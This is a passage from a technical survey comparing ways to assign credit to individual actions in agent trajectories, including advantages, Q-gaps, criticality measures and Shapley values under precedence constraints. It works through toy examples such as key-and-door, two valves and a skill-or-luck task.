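The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first residual remains, which varies little but is biased by the critic's errors. At λ = 1 the sum equals the observed return from step t minus V(sₜ). In training, the critic's errors do not bias this estimate, but it varies a lot because it includes the effects of every later action. When the only reward comes at the end, as *TPPO* (2026) notes for language-model reasoning, the estimate is the final reward minus V(sₜ) if there is no discount.

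A λ that works well for training can be a bad choice for interpreting a single episode. With exact values, λ = 1 and no discount, the advantage estimates in the successful key-and-door episode are 3/4 for the key, 1/2 for the corridor move and 1/2 for the door. The corridor move ties with the door because it gets credit for what the agent did afterwards. Over many episodes, its positive and negative estimates would cancel out. An analyst with only one trajectory can't average them, so λ = 0 is a better choice if the critic is accurate.

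If the experimenter can return to an intermediate state, estimating its value V doesn't require a critic. The policy completes the episode several times from that state, and the average return is the estimate. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) does this for language models that solve mathematical problems, where returning to a state only requires giving the model the text it had written so far. A reasoning step's estimated advantage is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. Most steps had an advantage close to zero. In one solution shown in the paper, a single step was critical, and every continuation after it succeeded.

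On two sets of mathematical problems, training with these estimates gave higher accuracy than training with a critic. It also took less total time, although each update was slower. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that GRPO in effect estimates the advantage in this way only at the start of the solution, which avoids most of the computation.

### How errors enter the difference

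An advantage is usually a small difference between two larger numbers. If the estimates of Q and V have errors e_Q and e_V, the estimated advantage has error e_Q − e_V. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.62. An error of 0.05 in either estimate is small when predicting success, but it is more than twice the advantage and can reverse its sign. Estimates from fresh rollouts have no systematic error, but the random errors of the two averages add up. With success rates near 1/2, even 100 rollouts from each state leave a standard error of about 0.07 in the difference.

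Critic errors also shift credit between neighbouring actions. Suppose that in the key-and-door example the critic's only mistake is to value the corridor state at 0.7 instead of 0.5. With λ = 0, the key then scores 0.45, the corridor move −0.2 and the door 0.5. The corridor move has no effect but now looks like a mistake, and checking the sum would not reveal the problem because the total is still 0.75. If the critic instead overestimates every state by 0.2, the errors cancel for the first two actions. The door's score drops to 0.3 because no later estimate cancels the error in the last step.

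Picking the top k actions makes the problem of estimation errors worse. If most steps in a long trajectory have advantages close to zero, the largest estimates among them belong to the steps with the largest errors, and these steps can push actions with a moderate real effect out of the top k.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that critics in mathematical reasoning ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, looked at where such rankings fail, using an agent that did household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld. At randomly chosen states they tried several candidate actions, let the policy finish the episode three times after each, and checked whether the critic gave the more successful candidate a higher value. It did for 57% of 195 pairs. The critic's values for the two candidates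 typically differed by only 0.008. The critic was right for 53% of the half of the pairs whose values differed least, and for 71% of the quarter whose values differed most. In 12 pairs, one candidate succeeded every time and the other never did, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

Three continuations give only a rough standard for judging the critic, so some of the disagreements may not be the critic's errors. The pattern is fairly encouraging for finding critical actions, which by definition have large effects. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of the tasks when it always took the candidate whose next state had the highest value according to the critic, against 56.9% when it took the most common of its four candidates. A critic can identify some of the decisive actions even if it is nearly useless for ranking routine ones. Gao and colleagues use this in training by weighting each comparison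 according to how often differences of that size had agreed with real outcomes.

### Important states and important actions

Several measures of importance depend only on the state, so they describe how much was at stake when the agent acted. The best known is the Q-gap, the difference between the best and the worst available action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

*From Actions to Words* (2025) explains that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS uses this gap to pick scenes for a summary of an agent's behaviour. The states with the largest gaps can be nearly identical, so a later version replaces a scene only with a more important one of the same kind.

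The Q-gap between the best and worst actions can be large even when there is nothing to decide, because the worst action may be one that no sensible agent would take. For example, a driver on an empty straight road can always steer into a wall. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is small on the straight road. But this gap is zero when two actions are equally good and several others are disastrous, so it misses such states. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) also lists the gap between the best action and the average one.

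Spielberg and Azaria link criticality to the variance of Q across actions. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) defines importance as the reduction in the variance of the return that comes from choosing an action, which on average equals the variance of Q. If the policy's probabilities serve as weights, the variance of Q is also the average squared advantage:

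Varₐ Q(s,a) = Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a)²

A state's importance in this sense is the typical size of the advantages of the actions available there. The recorded action's advantage is the one the agent obtained.

Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the expected loss from taking n random actions in a row. Unlike the advantage, which compares an action with the policy, true criticality compares the policy with random behaviour and can cover several steps. For n = 1, it equals the negative of the average advantage of a uniformly random action. The table shows the measures for the original agent, which chooses at random, and for a skilled agent that always takes the key and opens the door.

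| Measure | Key | Corridor | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| advantage, original agent succeeds | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| advantage, original agent leaves the door shut | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Q-gap, original agent, either episode | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| true criticality with n = 1, original agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| advantage, skilled agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true criticality with n = 1, skilled agent | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Actions that the skilled agent always takes have an advantage of 0, just as they have a resampled Shapley value of 0. Finding what the agent's success depends on requires the Q-gap, true criticality, or advantages relative to a weaker policy. The original agent acts randomly, so replacing its actions with random ones cannot make it worse, and its true criticality is 0 everywhere.

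Larger values of n matter when the agent can easily correct a single mistake. In Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues compared true criticality with a proxy that is easier to compute, the gap between the log-probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions. One random action had little effect unless this gap exceeded 5, whereas 16 in a row usually lowered the return even at a gap of about 1. A ranking of single-step advantages can miss such a stretch because no single action in it matters much. The proxy was less reliable in Pong, where it underestimated the importance of some states although the agent played almost perfectly.

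The agent's uncertainty is another substitute that takes little compute, but researchers disagree on how to interpret it. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) treats a state as critical when the policy gives a few actions much higher probability than the rest. Shen and colleagues instead treat high uncertainty as the sign of a critical state, because they measured large effects there in their search agent. *DiVeR* (2026) does the same for robots, whose candidate actions are similar while the arm moves through free space and diverge just before it grasps an object.

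The disagreement seems to come from comparing the agent's action with different alternatives. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* considers random actions, which are most harmful where a good agent is sure of its move. Shen and colleagues resampled from the agent's own policy, and an agent that is sure of its move would make the same move again.

### Mistakes and good moves

The sign of the advantage distinguishes good actions from bad ones, which a measure that depends only on the state cannot do. The Q-gap at the door, for example, is 1 whether or not the agent opens it. In the failed episode, ranking actions by signed advantage puts the agent's best action, picking up the key, first. Ranking by absolute advantage puts leaving the door shut first. The absolute advantage is the better default for explaining a success or a failure, with the sign reported next to it. Training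 needs the sign because the update should make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Ranking actions by the absolute value of their advantage treats good moves and mistakes unevenly. Suppose a state offers one good and one bad action whose Q-values differ by d, and the policy takes the good one with probability p. The good action then has an advantage of (1 − p)d and the bad one −pd. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, these are 0.01d and −0.99d. The ranking will therefore pick out a competent agent's rare mistakes and any unusual moves that turned out to be improvements, but it will miss the routine good actions on which the agent's success depends.

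*Breaking Habits* (2025) presents this scaling as useful in training because it gives more weight to rare actions, which weakens accidental associations between what the agent sees and what it usually does. In a version of Key-to-Door and two other environments, agents trained on advantages coped better with situations outside their usual trajectories.

### Dependence on later behaviour and on rewards

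The advantage measures an action's average quality, so taking the key has an advantage of 1/4 whether the agent then opens the door or leaves it shut. If the policy opened the door 99% of the time, taking the key would have an advantage of 0.495, and opening the door would have an advantage of only 0.01.

Li and colleagues consider this a serious defect. In their two-branch task, a random policy has an expected return of 1/2 on either branch, so the first action has an advantage of 0 whichever branch it selects. But if the agent took the branch without the coin and then made the winning choice, a different first action would have replaced a certain reward with a coin toss. They argue that the first action deserves credit in that episode.

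This objection is fair when explaining a particular success, but weaker when training a policy, because a random policy gains nothing by selecting that branch more often until it learns what to do there. Once it always makes the winning choice at the end, the branch is worth 1 and the other is worth 1/2, so selecting it has an advantage of 1/4 if the policy still chooses between the branches at random. It is also useful that the advantage ignores later events, since the agent could not have known about them when it acted. An analyst who finds the policy's later behaviour unrepresentative can compute the advantages under a better policy.

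Li and colleagues further object that advantages assign credit by closeness in time to the reward. This is true of discounted scores, since a discount factor γ largely removes effects that arrive more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps later, as Schulman and colleagues note. For γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps. Undiscounted advantages do not give more credit to actions closer to the reward, and an action that has no effect on the return scores 0 wherever it occurs. Li and colleagues' own comparison confirms this for the last action on the coin branch.

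The advantage is just as counterfactual as a score that explicitly replaces the action. *DeltaTrace* (2026) proves that the advantage equals the average difference in return between keeping an action and replacing it with a fresh sample from the policy, if the policy finishes the episode in both cases.

The advantage also requires at least one reward per episode, as do Shapley values of the return, and many logs of robots or software agents contain none. A learned reward model or an automatic check of the final result can supply them, but any errors it makes carry over into Q and V. Measures of uncertainty need no rewards. *DiVeR* computes its score from the candidate actions alone. The score correlates with criticality measured by rollouts, though like other state measures it has no sign.

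## How the order of actions in time links the two measures

In the key-and-door example, the Shapley values are 3/8 each for the key and the door, and the advantages are 1/4 for the key and 1/2 for the door, so both have the same total. The Shapley value averages over every order of the actions, including those in which the door comes before the key, while the advantage uses only the order in which the agent performed them.

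Ignoring time causes a difficulty because each action in a trajectory responds to a state that earlier actions produced, whereas the Shapley value was designed for teams whose members can join or leave independently. If a simulation replaces the key action but keeps the door action, the agent may try the door without a key, when it cannot open. A random policy might do that, but the episode has a probability of zero under a policy that tries the door only when it has the key. The problem is starker when a software agent creates a file at turn 3 and edits it at turn 9, because a simulation that replaces turn 3 may leave no file to edit at turn 9.

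In a long trajectory, almost every coalition keeps an action that follows a replaced one. The exceptions are the prefixes, which keep the first t actions and replace the rest. A trajectory of T steps has T + 1 prefixes among its 2^T coalitions, which is 4 out of 8 for 3 steps but 21 out of more than a million for 20 steps. Many of the other coalitions are still possible episodes, because a replacement may match the recorded action or make no difference later. Even so, the Shapley values in a long trajectory depend heavily on what happens in states that the agent never visited.

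### Leaving out some of the orders

One remedy is to average only over orders that make sense. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give each order π a weight w(π), where the weights are not negative and add up to 1:

φₜ = Σ_π w(π) × [v(P_π(t) ∪ {t}) − v(P_π(t))]

Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. A weight of zero removes an order altogether.

Frye and colleagues developed this restriction on orders for the inputs of prediction models, because they wanted to drop the symmetry axiom. If one input completely determines another, both carry the same information, and symmetry requires them to share the credit equally, although an analyst might prefer to give all of it to the cause. In one test, a neural network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Frye and colleagues required age, sex, race and native country to enter before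 inputs that these might influence, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value when all orders counted, but it had the largest score of any input under the restriction.

Every choice of weights satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. Frye and colleagues also state that only these weighted averages satisfy all three, but weights that include negative numbers and add up to 1 satisfy them too. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, include the missing condition, monotonicity, which requires that no player have a negative score if adding a player never lowers the value of a coalition.

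Game theorists had already studied restricted orders by 1992, when Faigle and Kern introduced the Shapley value under precedence constraints. *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints* (Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz, 2015) restates it. The analyst lists which players must enter before which others. An order is admissible if it respects the list, and a coalition is feasible if it contains, for each member, every player who must enter before that member. A player's score is its average marginal contribution over all admissible orders, weighted equally.

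Without symmetry, the axioms need another condition to determine the scores. Faigle and Kern's condition applies to games whose value becomes 1 once every member of some feasible group is present. Each member's share must be proportional to the number of admissible orders in which that member is the last of the group to enter. Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) explain in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* that this is because the last member to arrive determines whether the group forms.

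Suppose the door stands in a dark room, so the agent needs a lamp as well as a key, and it can collect them in either order. The policy makes each of the three choices correctly half of the time. In the recorded episode, the agent took the key, then the lamp, and opened the door. With resampling from the policy, the scores are:

| Orders allowed | Key | Lamp | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 7/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 |
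| key and lamp before door | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/2 |
| chronological order only | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Strict chronology gives the lamp twice as much credit as the key only because the agent happened to pick it up second. Requiring only that both come before the door stops the pickup order from affecting their credit, and still excludes the orders in which the door comes too early. It also leaves fewer coalitions to simulate than allowing every order would.

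Algaba and colleagues show that under a partial order, a player who contributes nothing can change how the others divide the credit. Suppose the return is 1 if the agent takes both the key and the lamp, and 0 if a null action replaces either one. Each action then scores 1/2. Suppose the agent also polishes the key, which has no effect on the return but can only come after taking the key. There are now three admissible orders. The lamp comes after the key in two of them and before it in one, so the lamp's score rises to 2/3 and the key's falls to 1/3. This is a concern for trajectories, which contain many routine steps. Algaba and colleagues propose a different solution that counts only the orders among the members of the group that earns the return, here the key and the lamp, which restores 1/2 each. The problem doesn't arise if all orders are admissible or if only one is.

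Lee and colleagues add numerical priorities to the constraints. Where the constraints leave the order open, a player with a higher priority tends to enter later. They suggest varying one player's priority to see how much its score depends on the order. In the original key-and-door example, with no constraints, this would move the key's score between 1/4 and 1/2. If an action's score hardly changes, its effect does not depend much on the other actions.

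### A single order gives prefix differences

An analyst rarely knows which actions in a trajectory depend on which others. A cautious analyst assumes that every action may depend on all the earlier ones, so the only possible order is chronological. Bao and colleagues prove a lemma about this case for a language model's reasoning steps, and the lemma applies to any trajectory.

Let Pₜ be the first t actions. Its value v(Pₜ) is the prefix value, the expected return if the agent keeps these actions and the policy completes the episode. If 1, 2, …, T is the only admissible order, the score of step t is

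φₜ = v(Pₜ) − v(Pₜ₋₁)

The score of step t is its average marginal contribution over the admissible orders. Only one order is admissible, so the average has a single term. The actions before t in that order are exactly Pₜ₋₁, and adding t gives Pₜ, so the score is v(Pₜ) − v(Pₜ₋₁).

In a deterministic environment without a discount, this difference is the advantage. Keeping the first t actions produces the recorded rewards and brings the agent to the recorded state sₜ₊₁, from which the policy continues:

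v(Pₜ) = r₁ + … + rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

Subtracting the same expression for t − 1 leaves

φₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) = A(sₜ,aₜ)

If we use only the order in time instead of averaging over all T! orders, the Shapley value reduces to the advantage. In the key-and-door example, the prefix values are 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and their successive differences are the advantages 1/4, 0 and 1/2. This calculation never keeps an action in an off-track state, so the analyst does not have to decide what such an action would mean.

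When the environment is random, the result depends on how the simulation handles chance. If the simulation restarts from the recorded state after step t, the prefix difference includes luck, because it is the advantage plus the chance term. With the lock that jams half of the time, a successful attempt at the door raises the prefix value by 3/4, of which 1/4 is the advantage and 1/2 is luck. Replaying the recorded actions from the start with new chance events removes this luck, but the replay may reach step t in a different state. If the agent still repeats its recorded action there, the prefix difference is the average advantage of that action over all the states the replay might reach.

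Frye and colleagues computed prefix differences on real data, although their time steps were measurements, not actions. They trained a network to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The chronological scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. The running total of the chronological scores closely followed the accuracy of separate models trained on only the first t steps, so the scores are a good guide to how soon one could stop recording. However, they would make a poor list of critical moments, because each recording begins at an arbitrary point and no part of it is systematically more informative. The early steps score highly only because the later ones repeat their information.

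### Who gets the credit for a joint effect

Chronology affects how actions share the credit for what they add together, beyond what each adds alone. In the key-and-door game, the Shapley value splits the joint 1/4 equally between the two actions, whereas chronology gives all of it to the door, the action that completes the pair. Lee and colleagues make this an axiom by requiring that, if a feasible group earns something only when all its members are present, a member that must enter before another member of the group gets no credit for it.

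In a long chain, this makes the advantages very uneven. Suppose ten steps are all necessary and the policy gets each one right half of the time. In a successful episode, the last step has an advantage of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on down to 1/1024 for the first. All ten have a Shapley value of about 0.1. When a weak agent succeeds by luck, ranking its actions by advantage would mostly select the final steps, even though every step was necessary. This unevenness comes more from the agent's unreliability than from the passage of time. If the policy got each step right 99% of the time, the advantages would range only from about 0.009 to 0.01.

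The joint effect can also be negative. Suppose a tank fills if the agent opens at least one of two valves. The policy opens each with probability 1/2, and in the recorded episode the agent opened both. The starting value is 3/4, since the tank stays empty only if both valves stay closed. Opening the first valve raises the expected return to 1, and opening the second doesn't change it, so the advantages are 1/4 and 0. Either valve alone would add 1/4, but the pair also adds 1/4, so their joint effect is −1/4. All of this joint effect is included in the second valve's advantage because that valve was opened later, which lowers its advantage from 1/4 to 0.

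Frye and colleagues call an order that puts causes first "distal", because it favours explanations in terms of root causes. In their census data, the causes scored at least as high with this order as they had when all orders were used. The valves follow the same pattern, but putting the key first lowers its score from 3/8 to 1/4. Chronological order favours the earlier of two actions if either would have been enough, and the later one if success needs both.

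### Keeping an action in a state the agent never visited

The Shapley values of the two actions depend on the rule for keeping the second action when the simulation has left the first valve closed. Under one rule, the simulated agent opens the second valve whatever happened before. Either action alone then guarantees a full tank. Each action adds 1/4 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of 1/8.

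Li and colleagues use a different rule in their counterfactual simulation, where the agent repeats its recorded action only if it is in the recorded state and otherwise samples a new action from the policy. Suppose the coalition contains only the second action. Half of the time, the new first action opens the first valve, and the tank will fill. The other half of the time, the agent is not in the recorded state, so it samples a new second action, which opens the second valve with probability 1/2. The value of the coalition is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, the same as if the simulation had kept no recorded actions. Under this rule, the second action adds nothing to any coalition and scores 0, while the first scores 1/4.

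| Measure | First valve | Second valve |
|---|---|---|
| advantage | 1/4 | 0 |
| single-step replacement, actions kept in every state | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, actions kept in every state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| single-step replacement, actions kept only in recorded states | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley value, actions kept only in recorded states | 1/4 | 0 |

Keeping an action whatever state the agent is in treats the trajectory as a plan fixed in advance, which is reasonable for a robot that plays back stored motor commands without checking the result. Keeping an action only in the state where it was recorded treats it as a response to that state. This suits an agent that could see the open valve, since by then nothing it did could stop the tank from filling.

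The Shapley values match the advantages here because the second action made no difference in the state where the agent took it. They don't match in general. In the key-and-door example, the key and the door score 3/8 each under either rule.

Keeping actions only in recorded states has a serious drawback when states hardly ever recur. For a language-model agent, the state includes the conversation so far, so after one different response no later state can match the recorded one. From then on, the simulation ignores every recorded action, including those it was supposed to keep. The value of a coalition is then simply the prefix value of the unbroken run of kept actions at its start. Write Dⱼ for the prefix difference v(Pⱼ) − v(Pⱼ₋₁). A coalition obtains Dⱼ only if it contains all of the first j actions, so the Shapley value divides Dⱼ equally among them:

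φₜ = Dₜ/t + Dₜ₊₁/(t+1) + … + D_T/T

Suppose a solution has ten steps and only the fifth affects the expected return, raising it by 1/2. The fifth step's advantage is 1/2, and every other step's is 0. By this formula, each of the first five steps has a Shapley value of 1/10, so the scores don't distinguish the decisive step from the four before it. The same happens in robot control with continuous states if the rule requires an exact match. Accepting near matches would help, but the scores would then depend on the tolerance, as with logged episodes. Li and colleagues ran their training experiments in small tabular environments, where a simulated episode can leave the recorded path and later rejoin it.

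### Integrating along a path instead of taking differences

Bao and colleagues derive prefix differences, but their own method, SPRM, does not use them. Errors in two neighbouring predictions can reverse the sign of a small difference, so SPRM makes predictions only about complete solutions.

A language model first converts the question and each reasoning step into a vector. A small recurrent network then reads all the vectors and predicts the probability that the final answer is correct. Bao and colleagues trained it on solutions from a collection of 220,000, using only whether each final answer was right. If zeros replace every vector, the network's output is close to 0.5. To score step t, they move all the vectors together in a straight line from zeros to their actual values x, and add up how strongly the prediction responds to that step along the way:

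δₜ = xₜ · ∫₀¹ ∇ₓₜ v(αx) dα

The scores of the steps and the question add up to v(x) − v(0), the prediction for the actual solution minus the prediction for the blank one. These scores are Aumann–Shapley values, a continuous version of Shapley values.

The key-and-door game shows what the integration does to a joint effect. Let x and y run from 0, where the policy resamples the action, to 1, where the agent keeps it. The expected return is

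v(x,y) = 1/4 + x/4 + y/4 + xy/4

The rate of change with respect to x is 1/4 + y/4. As x and y rise together from 0 to 1, its average is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, which is the key's Shapley value over all orders. The same calculation for the valves, with actions kept in every state, gives 1/8 each. A trained network is more complicated than this polynomial, so its scores need not equal any Shapley value of the real episode. But the example suggests that integration, besides reducing noise, divides joint effects among the steps, whereas prefix differences assign them to the last step.

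However, the path's intermediate points may not correspond to valid reasoning, so the path is not a causal intervention. To find out how the solution would have continued without the step, one has to remove the step and let the model continue from there.

Bao and colleagues used each kind of score to label training data for a step-scoring model, then compared the results on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that every step is correct. The average F1, which combines success on faulty and on correct solutions, was 35.5 with prefix differences and 50.2 with integration.

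This comparison is weaker than it looks. The three averages given for prefix differences are identical to those of OVM, a baseline that labels every step with the final outcome, so it is unclear whether the test involved prefix differences. The gain also depends on giving the question its own share of the credit. Without that share, F1 fell to 36.1. These results have no error bars. ProcessBench tests whether a method can find the first error. A correct prefix value should drop at that step, so accurate prefix differences should do well on this benchmark. If the gain is real, it probably comes from the difficulty of estimating prefix values rather than from dividing credit symmetrically.

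The complete method does better, with an F1 of 60.0. It separately tests each step by replacing it with a blank vector and checking how the prediction changes. Discarding labels whose sign disagrees with this test raised F1 from 50.2 to 55.4. The method then adds a score based on how often similar steps appear in successful solutions. In a comparison using the same base model and 20,000 training solutions, SPRM scored 58.5, compared with 57.0 for labels from a language-model judge, 34.9 for labels from rollouts and 29.5 for labelling every step with the outcome.

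SPRM's scores were also useful for training. Bao and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematical problems for 150 steps, starting from an accuracy of 55.0%. Accuracy reached 65.2% with rewards for correct answers alone, 58.2% when they added OVM's scores and 70.0% when they added SPRM's, averaged over three runs each. SPRM was less impressive at choosing among finished solutions. With 64 candidates per problem, it matched a simple majority vote at 90.0% on the MATH500 problems and was slightly behind on the easier GSM8K problems, at 97.0% against 98.3%.

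None of these results tests whether SPRM ranks steps correctly by importance. The training labels record only whether a step's score was positive, so a step that contributed a lot gets the same label as one that contributed slightly.

### Blame, praise and repair

If the original key-and-door agent leaves the key behind and then leaves the door shut, the return is 0, against an expected 1/4. When actions are credited in the order they happened, leaving the key scores −1/4 and leaving the door shut scores 0, because the return was already certain to be 0. The Shapley value gives each action −1/8. Single-step replacement gives both 0, since correcting either mistake alone would not have raised the return.

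Chronology is the better choice for explaining when the attempt failed. It identifies the point after which success was impossible, and it doesn't penalise an agent for what it did in a hopeless position. But it can mislead an engineer who is trying to repair the agent. If the engineer corrects only the first mistake, the agent will take the key but may still leave the door shut. If rerunning the agent is easy, the engineer can fix one mistake at a time, because each run will reveal the next one. If each round of changes takes a lot of work, it is more useful to list both mistakes from the start.

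How much praise the later actor deserves depends largely on what they knew. Suppose two people operate the tank's valves. If the second can see that the first valve is open, opening another achieves nothing, and a score of 0 is fair. If neither can see the other's valve, both acted equally well on what they knew. Giving all the credit to whoever acted a moment earlier then seems arbitrary, and the natural choice is to treat them symmetrically.

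The same distinction matters for training. An agent that can see the first valve should learn from an advantage of 0 that opening the second is pointless once the first is open. If the agent cannot see the first valve, opening the second raises the expected return, given what the agent knows, from 3/4 to 1. The action should then be reinforced, even though it turned out to be unnecessary in this episode.

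Symmetry can also produce perverse incentives when the scores have consequences. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) divide blame among a team of agents for the return it lost compared with optimal play. Their coalitions are sets of agents who switch to the best policies available while the others keep theirs. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for adopting a policy that improves the team's result.

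A variant of the key-and-door example shows how this can happen. One agent chooses between the key and a coin worth 0.1, and a second agent always leaves the door shut. If the first agent takes the key, the team earns 0, and the Shapley value assigns 0.05 of the lost return to the first agent and 0.95 to the second. If the first agent takes the coin, the team earns 0.1, but the first agent's share of the blame rises to 0.45. Its share rises because taking the coin, though the best choice with this partner, would prevent success with a partner that opened the door.

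Changing one agent at a time avoids the perverse incentive, but the blame doesn't add up to the loss. If the first agent takes the key, the two agents' blame totals 1.1 for a loss of 1. If it takes the coin, neither agent gets any blame for a loss of 0.9, because no single change would help. Fixing the order so that the first agent always enters first reduces its blame from 0.1 to 0 when it switches to the coin, as it should. The second agent has no such guarantee. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that never penalises an agent for an improvement, but it leaves some of the loss unassigned.

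The choice of comparison also matters for single agents. Resampling the action from the agent's own policy gives both habitual mistakes and habitual good moves a score of 0. Comparing the action with the best available alternative would reveal a habitual mistake, if the analyst can identify that alternative.

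## Counterfactual Shapley values: separating skill from luck

A simulation that replays an episode with different actions also needs a rule for chance events. Suppose the lock in the key-and-door example jams half of the time, but worked in the recorded episode. The replay can keep that outcome or draw a new one. Li and colleagues keep it for as long as the replay matches the recorded episode. From such replays they calculate Shapley values for the agent's actions, aiming to separate the effects of those actions from luck. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) developed the underlying theory to explain single events of any kind, such as a forest fire or a classifier's decision.

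### What would have happened this time

A structural causal model describes a system with one function for each variable. The function computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. In a decision process, for example, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, Uₜ)

where Uₜ is the noise. The reward and the agent's own choice have similar functions with their own noise terms. Once all the noise terms have values, the functions determine the whole episode.

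To answer a counterfactual question, we first infer from the record which values the noise terms could have had. We then change the action in question and recompute everything that follows with the same noise. For example, if the lock worked, its noise term must have had a value that makes the lock work, and it keeps that value in the replay.

A counterfactual score can differ sharply from an average effect. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a flu shot lowers the risk of flu from 91% to 1%. Alice gets the shot but still catches flu. A Shapley value based on average effects gives the shot a score of −0.81, because it usually prevents flu. But the shot never causes flu, so Alice would have caught it without the shot too. The shot made no difference, and its counterfactual score is 0.

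The quantity that their scores divide is the natural total effect. For a set Z of actions, it is

NTE(Z) = E[G − G_Z]

where G is the recorded return and G_Z is the return of a replay in which fresh draws replace the actions in Z. The other noise terms keep values consistent with the record. The effect is called natural because the replacements come from the way each variable normally behaves, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a reference value.

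Changing a whole set of variables matters when several causes would each have been enough, as with the two interchangeable keys. Drawing the replacements from their usual distribution matters because people prefer to explain events by unusual causes. Suppose a forest fire needs both lightning, which has a probability of 1%, and oxygen, which is present 99% of the time. A fresh draw would almost always include oxygen again but rarely lightning, so the Shapley values are 0.985 for lightning and 0.005 for oxygen.

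Lee and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers of coloured digits. Every zero in their data was white, so changing the hue could not affect how a classifier labelled it. Shapley values based on average interventions still credited the hue for how one classifier labelled zeros. The counterfactual method returned ranges for the hue's credit that included 0.

### How a replay proceeds

Li and colleagues apply this to trajectories. The replay starts in the recorded first state. As in the two-valve example, the agent repeats kept actions only while it is on track. Replacement actions come from a baseline policy, which is the agent's own policy during training.

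Chance events follow a similar rule. If both the state and the action match the record, the replay reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise it draws new ones.

For example, the simulation might replace the second, fourth and fifth actions of a five-step episode. The new second action leads to a different state, so the agent has to choose its third action again, although the simulation was meant to keep the recorded one. By chance, this choice leads back to the recorded fourth state. The replay could follow the record from there, but the replacement for the fourth action leads away from the recorded trajectory again.

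If the unreliable lock worked, the rule gives 3/8 each to taking the key and opening the door, the same as for a lock that never jams. If the lock jammed, both actions score 0, because no combination of replacements could have opened the door. Their advantages are 1/8 and 1/4 whether or not the lock jammed.

These scores therefore still depend on luck. They measure how much an action contributed given the luck the agent had, whereas the advantage measures how good the action was before the chance outcomes were known. Decomposing the return into advantages and chance terms gives the lock's behaviour a separate term. The counterfactual scores have no such term and leave out whatever would also have happened in the replay.

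### Four requirements on credit

Li and colleagues list four properties that credit should have, the first three of which come from the earlier work on explanation:

- Causal admissibility: an action that did not cause the outcome scores zero.
- Causal power: an action that did cause it has a non-zero score.
- Causal normality: of two actions with the same effect, the one compared with more probable alternatives gets more credit. An action the agent would have taken anyway gets less.
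- Effect scaling: with the same alternatives, a larger effect earns more credit.

They offer proofs that counterfactual Shapley values have all four. The argument for causal power is incomplete. It relies on the fact that an action with any effect adds a non-zero term to the average, but terms of opposite sign can cancel. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a variable raises the outcome indirectly and lowers it directly by half as much. The variable's Shapley value is zero even though its total effect isn't. They prove only that exact cancellation is confined to exceptional models, and suggest reporting the variance of an action's contributions along with their average, since a variance above zero would show that the action had some effect.

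The first requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because whether an action caused the outcome depends on the structural model. Two models can assign the same probabilities to everything in the environment but imply different outcomes if a different action had been taken in a particular episode.

### Skill and luck by hand

SkillLuck, a task with two branches from Li and colleagues, shows what information the scores add to the advantage. The last action determines the reward on the skill branch, and a fair coin determines it on the luck branch. The moves in between do nothing, so we can leave them out. The policy makes both choices at random, and there is no discount. In the recorded episode, the agent chose the skill branch and then the winning action.

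For this policy, selecting the skill branch has an advantage of 0. The winning choice raises the expected return from 1/2 to 1, an advantage of 1/2. For the Shapley values we need four coalition values:

| Actions kept | Expected return |
|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 |
| first | 1/2 |
| last | 3/4 |
| both | 1 |

The third row depends on the replay rule. Half the time, the new first action selects the skill branch again, so the agent is on track and repeats its winning choice for a return of 1. Otherwise the agent reaches the coin, where the expected return is 1/2. The average is 3/4.

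The first action contributes nothing if it enters first and 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 if it enters last, so its Shapley value is 1/8. The last action contributes 1/4 or 1/2, which averages to 3/8. The two values sum to 1/2, as the advantages do.

The advantage gives the first action no credit because a random agent makes the wrong choice in the skill branch half of the time, so that branch is no better than the coin. The Shapley value also includes a comparison in which the winning choice is already in place, and the first action's credit of 1/4 comes from that comparison.

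The same calculation for other episodes gives the following scores, assuming that the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent's last action:

| Episode | Advantage, first action | Advantage, last action | Shapley value, first action | Shapley value, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill branch, return 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
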